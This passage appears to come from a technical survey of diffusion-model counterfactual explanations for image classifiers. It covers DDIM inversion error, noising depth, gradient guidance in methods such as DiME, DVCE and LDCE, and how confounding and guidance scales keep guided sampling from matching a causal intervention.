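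| Signal variance left, α | Inversion with label | Inversion without label | Random noising | Flip rate, random noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.18 ± 0.71 | 5% |
| 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.58 ± 0.95 | 73% |
| 0.01 | −1.10 | −0.76 | −1.55 ± 0.99 | 94% |
| 0 | −1.50 | −0.98 | −2.00 ± 1.00 | 98% |

All three procedures fail when the noising is shallow. At α = 0.5 the two class centres are still 2.83 apart, and a case that starts near one of them doesn't reach the other. Even inversion with the label gives −1.5 + 4√α, which is correct only at full depth. Inversion should therefore run to the end of the schedule, since it loses no information by doing so.

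Random noising cannot afford to. For any member of class 1 with noise U, the result is

−2 + 4√α + √α · U + √(1 − α) · ε,

while the correct answer is −2 + U. The term 4√α is what remains of the old class, and √α · U is what remains of the individual. The same factor multiplies both, so noising deep enough to remove the class also removes the individual. At α = 0.01 the mean of −1.55 looks almost right, but only a tenth of U has survived, and a single draw can easily fall anywhere between −2.5 and −0.5.

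These figures assume deterministic denoising, which LDCE uses. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step loses more of the factual case from the same starting depth, so 4.5√α becomes 4.5α and the result at α = 0.5 is 0.25 ± 0.87.

Rasal and colleagues compared their method with Diff-SCM, which inverts images without their labels, on Morpho-MNIST, a version of the digit data in which they control how the digit affects the image. After random changes of digit, a separate classifier recognised the requested digit in 17% of Diff-SCM's images and 99.6% of those from their own method. Diff-SCM reconstructed unchanged images slightly better, with an average pixel error of 0.0041 against 0.0062, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two methods also guide the denoising differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing label. In the scalar example, inversion without the label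 still puts 95% of class 1 on the correct side of zero. Weak guidance is therefore more likely to explain the 17% than the missing label, which would mainly affect features that should have stayed the same.

### Where DDIM inversion goes wrong numerically

Real inversion takes finite steps, and these add an error of their own. Write s_t = √(1 − α_t) / √α_t for the ratio of noise to signal. If one divides the image by √α_t, each DDIM step simply adds a multiple of the predicted noise:

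x_{t+1} / √α_{t+1} = x_t / √α_t + (s_{t+1} − s_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t).

The step back subtracts the same multiple of a different prediction, ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t + 1), because at that point the sampler has only x_{t+1}. A round trip over one step therefore misses by

(s_{t+1} − s_t) · [ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_{t+1}, t + 1)].

The inversion formula treats the noise prediction as constant across the step. The resulting error is a product of two factors that both shrink with the step size, so the error of one step shrinks with the square of the step size, as Wu and colleagues prove. Halving the step size cuts each error to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls by about half.

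A single large step from α = 1 to α = 0.64 shows the problem for the case at 2.5 with its correct label. The clean value contains no noise, so a perfect network predicts zero, and the step gives 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 rather than the 2.1 that the exact flow would give. On the way back, the network predicts a noise of 0.24 from the value 2.0, and the step returns (2.0 − 0.6 × 0.24) / 0.8 = 2.32 instead of 2.5. An intermediate stop at α = 0.81 improves this to 2.39.

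In this example, the error always has the same direction because each DDIM step makes the case a little more typical of its class. If √α is written as the cosine of an angle, each step multiplies the distance from the class centre by the cosine of the change in angle, whether it adds or removes noise. With equal steps in angle, the counterfactual is −1.61 after 10 steps in each direction, −1.51 after 100 and −1.501 after 1,000. Even the 10-step error of 0.11 is much smaller than the error of 0.52 from leaving out the label.

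The decline is slower for images. In the original DDIM experiments, going from 10 steps to 1,000 reduced the mean squared reconstruction error by a factor of 140. If halving the step size halved the error, the squared error would have fallen by a factor of 10,000. The theoretical rate holds for small steps and a smoothly varying network, so it is a poor guide to how many steps a given model needs. It is more reliable to invert some factual images, regenerate them without guidance and compare the results with the originals.

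That check can still understate the error, because guidance makes denoising follow a different path from inversion, and smaller steps cannot remove the resulting error. Rasal and colleagues invert without extra guidance and then strengthen the label's influence during denoising. In a richer causal model of the same digits, the average pixel error for unchanged labels was 0.0056 without this strengthening, but rose to 0.020 at a guidance scale of 1.5 and 0.033 at a scale of 3.

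Wu and colleagues call the round-trip error structural because more training data does not remove it, and they replace DDIM with an exactly invertible sampler. But exact inversion does not make up for a missing label. The second term in their error bound covers this problem by measuring whether the factual case and its true counterfactual receive the same code. In the scalar example, inversion with the label gives both 2.5 and −1.5 the code 0.5, while exact inversion without the label gives them the codes 1.02 and −0.40.

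### How far to noise in practice

LDCE uses random noising, so the starting depth is one of its main settings. Farid and colleagues list start steps between 191 and 250 for their first version. In the version published in 2024, the start step for faces falls from 200 to 160. The noise schedule has 1,000 steps, but they use every second one to save time. It is unclear whether a start step of 191 refers to the original 1,000 steps or the 500 that remain.

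The commands that Farid and colleagues publish with their code answer this. They set a "strength" of 0.382 for ImageNet and 0.5 for flowers, and these shares of 500 are 191 and 250. The start steps therefore count the 500 remaining steps and correspond to about 382 and 500 of the original 1,000. The signal left follows from the schedule of Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model behind the variant LDCE-txt:

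| Data set (LDCE-txt) | Start step of 500 | Original step of 1,000 | α, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2024 version | 160 | 320 | 0.56 |
| Faces, first version | 200 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet and pets | 191 | 382 | 0.45 |
| Flowers | 250 | 500 | 0.28 |

A reader who took 191 for an original step would start at α = 0.77 and keep far more of the factual image. These α values don't apply to LDCE-cls, the class-conditional variant, which also starts at 191 but uses a different diffusion model.

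On ImageNet, the denoising starts from a code with slightly more noise than signal. In the scalar example, random noising to this depth would flip only about a quarter of the cases in class 1, yet LDCE-txt flips 84% of its ImageNet images. Most of the gap is probably because Farid and colleagues choose target classes close to the original one, which leaves less to change, and use much stronger guidance than the exact scale of 1.

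Images also differ from a single number because noise hides their features at different rates. Fine texture disappears early, while the broad layout survives until late in the noising. Farid and colleagues saw the same order in reverse in intermediate images during denoising, with blobs and shapes changing first and textures later. The starting depth therefore limits which kinds of change are possible. A shallow start may be enough to give a dog spots, but turning a birdhouse into an umbrella requires a new outline. Farid and colleagues list that pair among their failures and suggest starting deeper when the target class is distant. The only drawback they mention is the extra time, but with random noising a deeper start also preserves less of the factual image.

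There is no formula for the right depth. Farid and colleagues tuned it by hand on 10 to 20 examples, together with the guidance weights, to balance the flip rate against closeness and realism. These settings interact, since stronger guidance can partly compensate for a shallow depth. It is sensible to try several depths on a few images and use the shallowest at which a visible change in the image flips the target model's prediction.

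### Several explanations of one image

LDCE draws its noise at random, so each seed gives a different final image. Farid and colleagues show the results of five seeds for each of several images and find that the noise affects which features appear or disappear, at both large and small scales.

The advice to run several seeds makes sense for explanations, because a classifier may accept many changes as sufficient and one image shows only one of them. If a white head appears on a bird under every seed, the classifier probably relies on it. A feature that appears under one seed in five might be another way to get the same classification, or an accident of the noise.

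The spread across seeds should not be read as uncertainty about the true counterfactual. Rasal and colleagues do call the distribution of x_t given the clean image an "inference posterior", and in a diffusion model with a random sampler, x_t is one of the hidden variables and random noising draws plausible values of it. But that sampler also uses fresh noise at every later step, and regenerating the factual image would require those draws too. LDCE combines a random x_t with a deterministic sampler, so even denoising towards the original class would not return the original image. In the scalar example it gives 2.35 ± 0.71 at α = 0.5, when the correct value is 2.5.

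The posterior over the exogenous noise differs from the distribution used in random noising. Knowing that Y = 1 and X = 2.5 fixes U at 0.5, so the counterfactual has no spread. If the observer knew only that Y = 1 and X was above 2, the counterfactual would be −1.20 ± 0.60, with the spread coming from not knowing the exact value of X. The spread of random noising, √(1 − α), is the same for every case, however much is known about it, and choosing a deeper start widens it.

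Averaging over seeds does not recover the counterfactual either. The average is −2 + √α · (4 + U), which equals the correct −2 + U only if √α = U / (4 + U). For the observed case, α would have to be about 0.012. The right depth depends on U, so one can't choose it without already knowing U. For a member of class 1 that lies below its class average, U is negative and no depth gives the right average.

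## Guiding the denoising with the target model's gradients

After noising, the procedure has to denoise the factual image into one that the target model assigns to the requested class. The target model's gradient is the natural guide, but classifier guidance requires computing that gradient at a noisy image, and most target models were trained only on clean ones.

### Why the raw gradient fails

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) compares ways of guiding the denoising to explain a classifier of face photographs from the CelebA dataset. Each photograph was noised through 60 of 200 steps. Denoising without guidance changed the classifier's answer in 8.6% of cases. Guidance with the classifier's gradient at the noisy image raised this only to 19.7%, while guidance with gradients from a clean image, computed by the paper's DiME method, raised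 it to 97.9%.

A gradient can be adversarial even on a clean image, so unfamiliar input is only part of the problem. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, gave an ordinary ImageNet classifier an estimate of the clean image at every denoising step and still got adversarial results. When they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the picture hardly changed, yet the classifier gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99.

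In principle, the target model f and the diffusion model together determine what the guidance at a noisy image should be. Many clean images x_0 could have led to x_t, and f can classify each of them. The right probability for x_t is the average of these answers:

p_f(y | x_t) = ∫ p_f(y | x_0) p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0.

Exact guidance would follow the gradient of the logarithm of this average. Nobody can compute the average exactly for images, so practical methods use approximations that take less compute.

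### Giving the target model a cleaner input

Diff-SCM avoids the problem by training its classifier on noised images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds the classifier into the denoising network. A layer in the middle predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", from the noisy image. The user overwrites one of these predictions, and the rest of the network denoises the image to match. When the method was used to add smiles to faces, a separate classifier detected the change in 97.9% of cases. Neither approach can explain a classifier that someone else has already trained.

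DiME leaves the target model as it is and gives it a finished picture. At each noise level t, it does the following:

1. Denoise the current noisy image all the way to a clean one, without guidance.
2. On the clean image, compute a classification loss for the requested class and a perceptual loss, which measures the distance from the factual image in another network's features.
3. Use the gradients of these losses to guide one step of the main denoising process, from t to t − 1.

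The exact formula averages over the possible clean images, but the method uses only one random draw from them. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that the resulting errors partly cancel out over the many steps. If the final picture doesn't flip the classifier's prediction, they repeat the whole run with more weight on the classification loss. The lowest of their three weights flipped the prediction for 80.1% of the images and the highest for 97.7%, but higher weights also made the pictures less realistic.

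The first step makes DiME slow. When DiME starts at level 60, the inner runs call the denoising network 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 times, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues give. The number of calls grows roughly as T², where T is the number of steps, so doubling T roughly quadruples the work.

In DiME, Jeanneret and colleagues rearrange the noising formula, treat the noise as fixed, and multiply the gradient at the clean image by 1/√α_t. They considered backpropagating through the whole inner run, which means computing how each later image depends on each earlier one, but rejected it because it needs too much memory. Farid and colleagues, among others, wrongly describe DiME as doing this, and so attribute to it a second computational burden that it doesn't have.

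This shortcut exaggerates the gradient. In the scalar example at α_t = 0.45, the observed case of 2.5 has an average noised value of 1.68. At that value, exact guidance gives a gradient of −2.7, while the shortcut gives about −6.0. The loss weights could absorb a constant factor, but 1/√α_t is largest at the start of denoising, when the clean image is least certain.

A one-step estimate removes the inner run. DVCE, by Augustin and colleagues, uses the formula for x̂_0 from the first section, which needs only the noise prediction that the sampler has already made. It then backpropagates through that one call to the denoiser. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) avoid this backpropagation in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. Their method, FastDiME, uses the gradient at the clean estimate in place of the gradient at the noisy image. The amount of computation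 then grows in proportion to T, and they report a speed-up of up to 20 times.

Weng and colleagues consider the one-step estimate an improvement in quality too, because it is the average of all the clean images that DiME might have drawn and therefore gives steadier gradients. However, the classifier's output for an average image can differ from its average output over the individual images. In the scalar example, a noised value of 0 is halfway between the classes. The possible clean values cluster around −2 and 2, but their average is 0, which is rare in either class. At α_t = 0.45, the gradient through the one-step estimate is −4.3, about three times the exact gradient of −1.3. With images, the estimate is a blur of several possible pictures, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may respond to it unpredictably.

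*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing DiME's inner run with a one-step estimate on smiles in CelebA. With nothing else changed, the flip rate fell from 97.2% to 55.2% and the FID rose from 3.2 to 95.8. Making the guidance eight times as strong brought the flip rate to 100%, but the FID was still 15.9. FastDiME reaches a flip rate of 99.0% and an FID of 4.2 on the same task, but it also restricts changes to part of the image, so its results do not show that the one-step estimate is harmless by itself.

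### Removing adversarial changes

ACE reverses the roles of the classifier and the diffusion model. Instead of steering the denoising, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, carry out an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but put a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Let F(x') be the result of adding a little noise to an image x' and denoising it again. ACE searches for the x' that minimises

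L(f(F(x')), y') + λ_d · d(x', x^F),

where L is the classification loss. Denoising wipes out fine patterns of the kind that adversarial attacks rely on, so the search has to find changes that survive it. The noising is shallow, only 5 of 50 steps, because deeper noising might change the class by itself. A second stage restores the factual image wherever the attack changed little.

ACE's search takes 50 rounds, and each one backpropagates through all the denoising steps. Jeanneret and colleagues count about 500 calls to the denoiser per explanation, far fewer than for DiME, but the backpropagation uses a lot of memory.

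ACE attacks the classifier and the filter together, so its explanations might not apply to the classifier alone. Jeanneret and colleagues checked two of them by photographing people. Many of the pictures that changed "young" to "old" showed a frown, so they photographed a person with and without a frown, and the unfiltered classifier's answer changed. They also found that it labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when the person was not, and that red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These tests involved very few people, but they did not depend on a diffusion model.

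DVCE deals with adversarial gradients by adding a second classifier that is adversarially robust, meaning it was trained with attacked images until small perturbations no longer fooled it. The gradients of robust classifiers tend to show recognisable features, but robust training lowers accuracy, so few people would want to use such a classifier as the target model.

At each step, DVCE computes the gradient v of the target model and the gradient w of the robust model, both through the one-step estimate. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it uses w. Otherwise it rotates w towards v until the angle is exactly 30°. For unit vectors, the resulting direction is

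u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w_⊥,

where w_⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, rescaled to length 1. A small step along u still raises the target model's score for the requested class, because u is less than 90° from v.

Augustin and colleagues also rescale the class gradient and the gradient of the distance from the factual image to fixed lengths, so that the same settings work for different images and classifiers. A drawback is that the guidance no longer weakens once the image has reached the new class. In the scalar example at α_t = 0.45, the exact gradient shrinks from −2.7 at the starting value to −0.07 at the centre of the new class, whereas a rescaled gradient would have the same magnitude at both points.

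The evidence that the rotation works is mainly pictures. Augustin and colleagues left the rotation out of their comparison with earlier methods and their study with 20 users, because the classifier they explained there was already robust. They also name the need for a robust model as a limitation, since someone has to train one for the data in question.

### LDCE step by step

Farid and colleagues wanted to avoid both the second classifier and the cost of ACE. Their method compares the target model's gradient with information that a class-conditional or text-conditional diffusion model already contains. Such a model can predict the noise with the requested class as an input, ε_c, or without it, ε_uc. By Bayes' rule,

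ε_c − ε_uc ≈ −√(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(c | z_t),

where c is the class and z_t is the noised code of the image. The difference therefore gives the direction in which the diffusion model would move the code to make it look more like c. The scaled gradient of the target model's classification loss estimates the same quantity, so Farid and colleagues treat large differences between the two as a sign of adversarial changes.

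The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode the factual image and add random noise up to the starting level.
2. Run the denoiser twice on the current code z_t, with and without the requested class, to get ε_c and ε_uc.
3. Compute a one-step estimate of the clean code from ε_uc, and decode it into an image x̂_0 that the target model can classify.
4. Compute two gradients with respect to z_t, both multiplied by √(1 − α_t): g for the classification loss and h for the distance |x̂_0 − x^F|, summed over all pixels.
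5. At each position i of the code, measure the angle between g_i and (ε_c − ε_uc)_i. Keep g_i if the angle is at most a threshold γ, and set it to zero otherwise.
6. Correct the noise prediction: ε̂ = ε_uc + η · (λ_c · g/‖g‖ + λ_d · h/‖h‖) · ‖ε_c‖.
7. Take a DDIM step with ε̂, and return to line 2 until no noise is left. Then decode the final code.

Farid and colleagues call line 5 consensus guidance. The threshold is 45° for the class-conditional version, LDCE-cls. For the text-conditional version, LDCE-txt, it ranges from 45° to 55° depending on the data set. LDCE-txt receives the class as a prompt, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Its autoencoder turns a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, so each angle is between two vectors of four numbers.

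Line 6 scales g after the filter is applied. As a side effect, deleting most of g does not weaken the guidance, because dividing by ‖g‖ restores its full length. If an eighth of the positions survive and their gradients are about equally large, each receives √8, or about 2.8, times the push it would have had without the filter.

The distance term pulls the decoded image back towards the factual one. Its weight λ_d ranges from 0.3 for LDCE-cls on ImageNet to 3.3 for LDCE-txt on faces. The factor η is 2 throughout.

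### Results on ImageNet

In 2023, Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with the image classifier ResNet-50 as the target model. For each photograph, they picked one of the four classes closest to the original class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Sum of absolute pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 6,453 |
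| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 12,337 |
| LDCE-cls | 83.1% | 14.0 | 12,375 |
| LDCE-txt | 84.4% | 21.0 | 11,577 |

With the filter, LDCE-cls produced much more realistic images, but its flip rate was about 15 percentage points lower. Farid and colleagues designed the filter to remove adversarial changes, and many of the lost flips probably depended on such changes. But the filter could also have lowered the flip rate by blocking real features that the target model uses and the diffusion model doesn't connect with the class. FID can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how realistic the images are.

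Even with the filter, both LDCE versions changed the pixels almost twice as much as DVCE, although some of this change comes from the autoencoder, which alters fine detail even where the content stays the same. The text version had an FID of 21.0 with the same filter, so the other version's 14.0 is probably due partly to a diffusion model trained on ImageNet itself.

ACE was too slow for this test, so Farid and colleagues compared it with LDCE on three pairs of similar classes. LDCE-cls flipped 88% of the images of zebras and sorrel horses, 100% of cheetahs and cougars, and 99% of Egyptian and Persian cats. The better of ACE's two versions reached 81%, 95% and 97%. Farid and colleagues write that LDCE outperforms ACE on nearly every criterion, but this depends on how one interprets S³, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced to measure closeness to the factual image. By that measure ACE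 did better, scoring between 0.78 and 0.92, while LDCE-cls scored between 0.62 and 0.78.

On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, LDCE-txt took 156 seconds to generate four counterfactuals (39 seconds per image) and DVCE took 210 seconds (about 53 seconds per image). ACE took 184 seconds to generate one.

Newer methods outperform all of these. Guo and colleagues collected results for the same three pairs, partly from earlier papers. Their table includes RCSB, which edits only inside a region chosen in advance, and their own MaskDiME, which updates the editable region at every step. Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the FID.

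| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0%, 222.9 | 0%, 322.8 | 0%, 268.2 |
| FastDiME | 14%, 96.5 | 20%, 193.6 | 18%, 133.0 |
| ACE (squared distance) | 81%, 67.7 | 97%, 107.3 | 95%, 74.1 |
| DVCE | 57.8%, 33.1 | 98.5%, 46.6 | 99%, 46.9 |
| LDCE-cls | 88%, 84.2 | 99%, 102.7 | 100%, 71.0 |
| RCSB | 94.7%, 8.0 | 100%, 23.0 | 100%, 17.2 |
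| MaskDiME | 99.7%, 32.5 | 100%, 36.2 | 100%, 37.4 |

RCSB therefore leads on realism and MaskDiME on flip rate. Comparing the FID values requires caution, because FID depends on the number of images and the results come from different papers. For example, DVCE appears more realistic than LDCE here, but Farid and colleagues found the opposite on 10,000 images. *FiRe* (Zeng, 2026) reports quality comparable to or better than that of the strongest recent baseline, at about three times the speed.

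DiME changes the classifier's decision for nearly every face image but for none of these animal images, so success on binary face labels is weak evidence that a method will work on a classifier with a thousand classes. Guo and colleagues still list noisy gradients on ImageNet as a limitation of MaskDiME.

### Whose explanation results?

An explanation should show what the target model responds to, but several of these methods also use another model that has information about the classes. Augustin and colleagues stated that class information should ideally come only from the classifier under study, and they chose an unconditional diffusion model for this reason. However, their robust classifier also adds class information.

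Farid and colleagues compared target and robust gradients over 100 images and 100 time steps, and found that 97.7% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. DVCE's limit is 30°, so it almost always mixes the two.

The angles alone do not show that the robust model dominates. The angle between two random directions in 196,608 dimensions is almost always within half a degree of 90°, so even an angle of 84° would mean far more agreement than chance. The mixed direction u also stays close to the target model's gradient, which accounts for cos² 30°, or 75%, of u's squared length.

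The pictures are stronger evidence. Farid and colleagues ran DVCE with the robust model alone and got nearly the same images as with both models. Likewise, in the ladybug example, the target model's gradient hardly changed the picture, while the robust model's gradient produced a visible weevil. A likely reason is that much of the target model's 75% is fine-grained noise with little visible effect, so most of the visible change comes from the other 25%. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) also describes DVCE as relying mainly on the robust gradient when the two models' gradients differ strongly.

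Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to explain three ordinary classifiers and observed that all three seemed to rely on roofs and towers to recognise churches and stupas. But all three explanations used the same robust model, so the roofs and towers could have come from that model rather than from the classifiers.

Farid and colleagues present their filter as a way to avoid such confounding. One advantage over DVCE is that it only deletes parts of the target model's gradient and never adds a direction from elsewhere. But the diffusion model's class direction determines which parts remain, and this selection can strongly influence the resulting explanation.

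Suppose the target model's gradient were pure noise, unrelated to any class. With four numbers per position and a threshold of 50°, about 12% of the positions would pass the filter by chance. The surviving gradients would have an average cosine of 0.79 with the diffusion model's class direction, and the rescaling would restore them to full strength. Different positions would pass at different steps, and over many steps the guidance would push the image towards the requested class, even though the target model had contributed no information about that class.

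Real gradients are not pure noise, so this does not show that LDCE's explanations are wrong. But a plausible picture and a successful flip are weak evidence about the target model, since any competent classifier should recognise a good picture of the new class. A fair test would be the comparison that Farid and colleagues used against DVCE, which generates images with the diffusion model's class direction alone and checks whether they differ from LDCE's. Another would replace the target model's gradient with noise. Farid and colleagues report neither test for LDCE, although their follow-up study of ResNet-50's errors suggests that at least some of the features LDCE finds are real.

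The filter is most likely to hide features that the target model uses but the diffusion model does not associate with the class. Weng and colleagues mention skin-lesion classifiers that may treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. A general text-to-image model is unlikely to associate rulers with malignant lesions, so the filter could remove the part of the gradient that a doctor would want to know about. Background features that are common in ordinary photographs, such as branches behind a bird, would be more likely to pass through the filter.

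Oueslati and colleagues report a related example. Their method uses what the generator has learned about how attributes occur together. When they tried to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in CelebA, it succeeded in 1.3% of cases, against 74.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes. They count the low rate as a strength because the images stay typical of the data. But someone who wants to know whether a beard classifier also responds to beards on women can't find out from a method that rarely produces such images.

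Weng and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by guiding the edit with a different model from the one under study. They train a classifier to recognise a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, and use it to remove the pacemaker from the image. Then they run the diagnostic model on the original and edited images and compare its predictions. It doesn't matter how strongly the guiding classifier shapes the edit, provided that only the pacemaker changes. However, the method requires someone to suspect the shortcut first and have labels for it.

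## When guidance amounts to an intervention and when it does not

Guided denoising is equivalent to sampling under an intervention if the class causes the image, nothing else influences both, and the guidance scale is 1 (Proposition 1). Methods that explain classifiers usually violate at least one of these conditions.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose that half the people in a collection of portraits are old, and that glasses are worn by 90% of the old people but only 10% of the young. Age also shows in the face, so it influences both the class "glasses" and the image. Write y = 1 for glasses and z for the age group. Guidance at scale 1 with a classifier for glasses aims at

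p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | y, z) · p(z | y),

whereas an intervention gives

p(x | do(y)) = Σ_z p(x | y, z) · p(z).

Only the last factor differs. By Bayes' rule, 90% of the people with glasses are old, so 90% of the guided portraits show old people. Giving everyone glasses would not change anyone's age, so 50% of the portraits under the intervention show old people. A counterfactual keeps each person's age the same. Only 10% of the people in the portraits without glasses are old, so 10% of the counterfactual portraits made from them show old people.

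Recovering the noise of the factual image does not solve this problem. Suppose a number measures how old a face looks, with mean −2 for young people, mean 2 for old people and variance 1 in both groups. Assume that within each class this number is unrelated to the rest of the image. Ideal inversion with the label, followed by guidance at scale 1, then keeps a face at the same percentile of apparent age within its class. A typical young face, at −2, is at the 45th percentile of people without glasses. The 45th percentile of people with glasses is 1.72, so the edit adds glasses and makes the face look old. Applied to everyone without glasses, the edit moves about three quarters of them from below zero to above it.

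The remedy is to record z and give it to both the diffusion model and the classifier:

∇log p(x_t | z) + ∇log p(y | x_t, z) = ∇log p(x_t | y, z).

If inversion and denoising both hold z at its factual value, the young face stays at −2. Interventional sampling would first draw z from p(z) and then apply guidance.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris acknowledge that guidance in Diff-SCM falls short of an intervention when a third variable influences both the class and the image. Pearl's action step requires cutting the class off from its causes, but an ordinary classifier's gradient still passes on information about the third variable. They call the resulting intervention "not correct" and leave the extension to larger causal models for future work. They also note that even in their own two-variable experiments, an intervention on the class changes every variable correlated with it in the data.

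In preliminary experiments on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, Rasal and colleagues found that changing a person's smile sometimes also caused hair loss or removed their glasses. They therefore added four more labels from the data set (male, wearing lipstick, bald and wearing a hat) as an additional parent of the image and kept them fixed during the edits. They give no count of the unwanted changes before and after, so it is hard to tell how much this helped. This approach can only help with attributes that have labels.

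Some correlated changes are correct. In the same causal model, smiling causes the mouth to open, so Rasal and colleagues change both when they intervene on the smile. We need the causal graph to know that the mouth should change with the smile and the hair should not, because the images alone cannot show this.

### Guidance scales other than 1

With a guidance scale s, the target is a density proportional to

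p(x) · p(y | x)^s.

By Bayes' rule, the guided distribution is also proportional to p(x | y)^s · p(x)^(1−s). At s = 1 it is p(x | y), which equals the interventional distribution if there is no confounding. At other scales it differs from the interventional distribution, even with a perfect classifier and the right causal graph.

A larger scale also makes confounding worse. Suppose noise has hidden the glasses in a portrait but the person's age is still visible. The classifier can then use only age, and the target density's odds of an old face are 9^s to 1 at scale s. The share of old faces is therefore 75% at scale 0.5, 90% at scale 1 and 98.8% at scale 2. It falls to the correct 50% only at scale 0, where there is no guidance towards glasses.

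Guided samplers do not sample from their target density. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed this for the random sampler and DDIM. They studied classifier-free guidance, which replaces a classifier's gradient with the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the class. An exact classifier would produce the same guidance, so their result also covers that case. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the samplers miss the target because multiplying the noised densities at each step is not the same as noising their product.

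The difference can be large. In the scalar example with s = 5, the target density for class 0 has a median of about −2.1, while DDIM produces values with a median of about −3.6. The target density barely differs from the class itself, because the classifier already assigns class 0 a probability near 1 for most of its members. But at high noise levels the classes overlap, so the classifier assigns intermediate probabilities to every value and its gradient is large. Multiplying that gradient by five pushes the sample far beyond the centre of the class.

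This also spoils individual counterfactuals. For the case with X = 2.5, the correct noise is 0.5 and the correct counterfactual is −1.5. Starting from that noise, exact guidance with DDIM gives:

| Guidance scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.09 |
| 1 | −1.50 |
| 3 | −2.68 |
| 5 | −3.30 |

At a guidance scale of 5, a case that was half a unit above the average of its old class ends up 1.3 units below the average of its new one. Diff-SCM used a scale of 0.7 for digits and recovered the noise without the label. In this example, the same settings give −0.27, which is barely across the class boundary.

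### When guidance strengthens the wrong attributes

A single guidance scale causes another problem when the diffusion model takes several attributes as input. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call it attribute amplification. To change only a person's sex, one gives the model the new sex along with the person's existing age and expression. A scale above 1 then strengthens all three, so the face may also smile more broadly. This can happen even when the causal graph is correct and the attributes are independent.

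Xia and colleagues found such changes in three data sets. On CelebA-HQ, making a face female also strengthened its smile, and adding a smile made one person look older and gave them glasses. On mammograms, changing breast density made circular skin markers more prominent. On chest X-rays, adding or removing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) also made the patients' recorded race and sex easier for a classifier to detect.

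Their remedy is to give each group of attributes its own scale. One group contains the attributes that the intervention sets and everything downstream of them in the causal graph. The other contains the attributes that should stay the same. The noise prediction becomes

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + Σ_m s_m · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c_m) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)],

where c_m contains only the attributes in group m and ∅ contains none. The scale for the first group can then be high while the scale for the second stays low. The diffusion model itself needs no retraining, provided that it has a separate input for each attribute.

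Xia and colleagues measured amplification by comparing how well a separate classifier detected each attribute with and without extra guidance. They used the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. In smile edits on CelebA-HQ, the method of Rasal and colleagues with strong guidance raised the AUC for smiling by 12.9 points, but also raised the AUC for sex by 3.0. With separate guidance scales, the AUC for smiling rose by 13.1 points and the AUC for sex fell by 1.5. In edits of recorded sex on chest X-rays, the unwanted change in other attributes was 10.7 points with a single scale and 0.6 with separate scales.

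The method needs labels for the attributes and a causal graph to group them. It also assumes that the groups are independent given the noised image. Glasses and age would violate this assumption at high noise levels, where neither is clearly visible and the two are about as correlated as in the population. Guidance towards "glasses" alone would therefore still shift the images towards old faces. Xia and colleagues recommend putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, but the method then cannot strengthen one without the other. The images still do not follow the interventional distribution, because the scale for the changed attributes is above 1.

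### The target model's output is an effect

So far we have treated the class as a cause of the image. To explain a target model f, however, we need to change its output, Ŷ = f(X). Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) stress in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* that this output is always an effect of the image, whereas the true label may be a cause of the image or share a cause with it.

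Setting Ŷ from outside would replace f with a constant and leave the image alone. The truncated factorisation gives the same result. The joint distribution is p(x) · p(ŷ | x), and an intervention on Ŷ deletes the second factor. At every noise level,

∇log p(x_t | do(ŷ)) = ∇log p(x_t).

Intervening on the classifier's output would not introduce the classifier's gradient into the sampling process. Guidance with the target model uses that gradient, so it conditions on the output, and it is wrong to call this an intervention on it.

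One could instead treat the target model's output as an estimate of the true label, and the intervention as an intervention on that label. This restores the right causal direction, at least for digits, but the result is correct only if the target model makes the same predictions as an ideal classifier. Someone who wants to explain a model usually can't assume that.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

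Asking what the image would have been had the model answered differently can also mean asking what would have had to be different earlier on for the same model to give that answer. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers define this formally for structural causal models. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the exogenous noise, preferably by as little as possible, whereas an interventional counterfactual keeps the noise and changes an equation.

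They illustrate the difference with three equations:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z.

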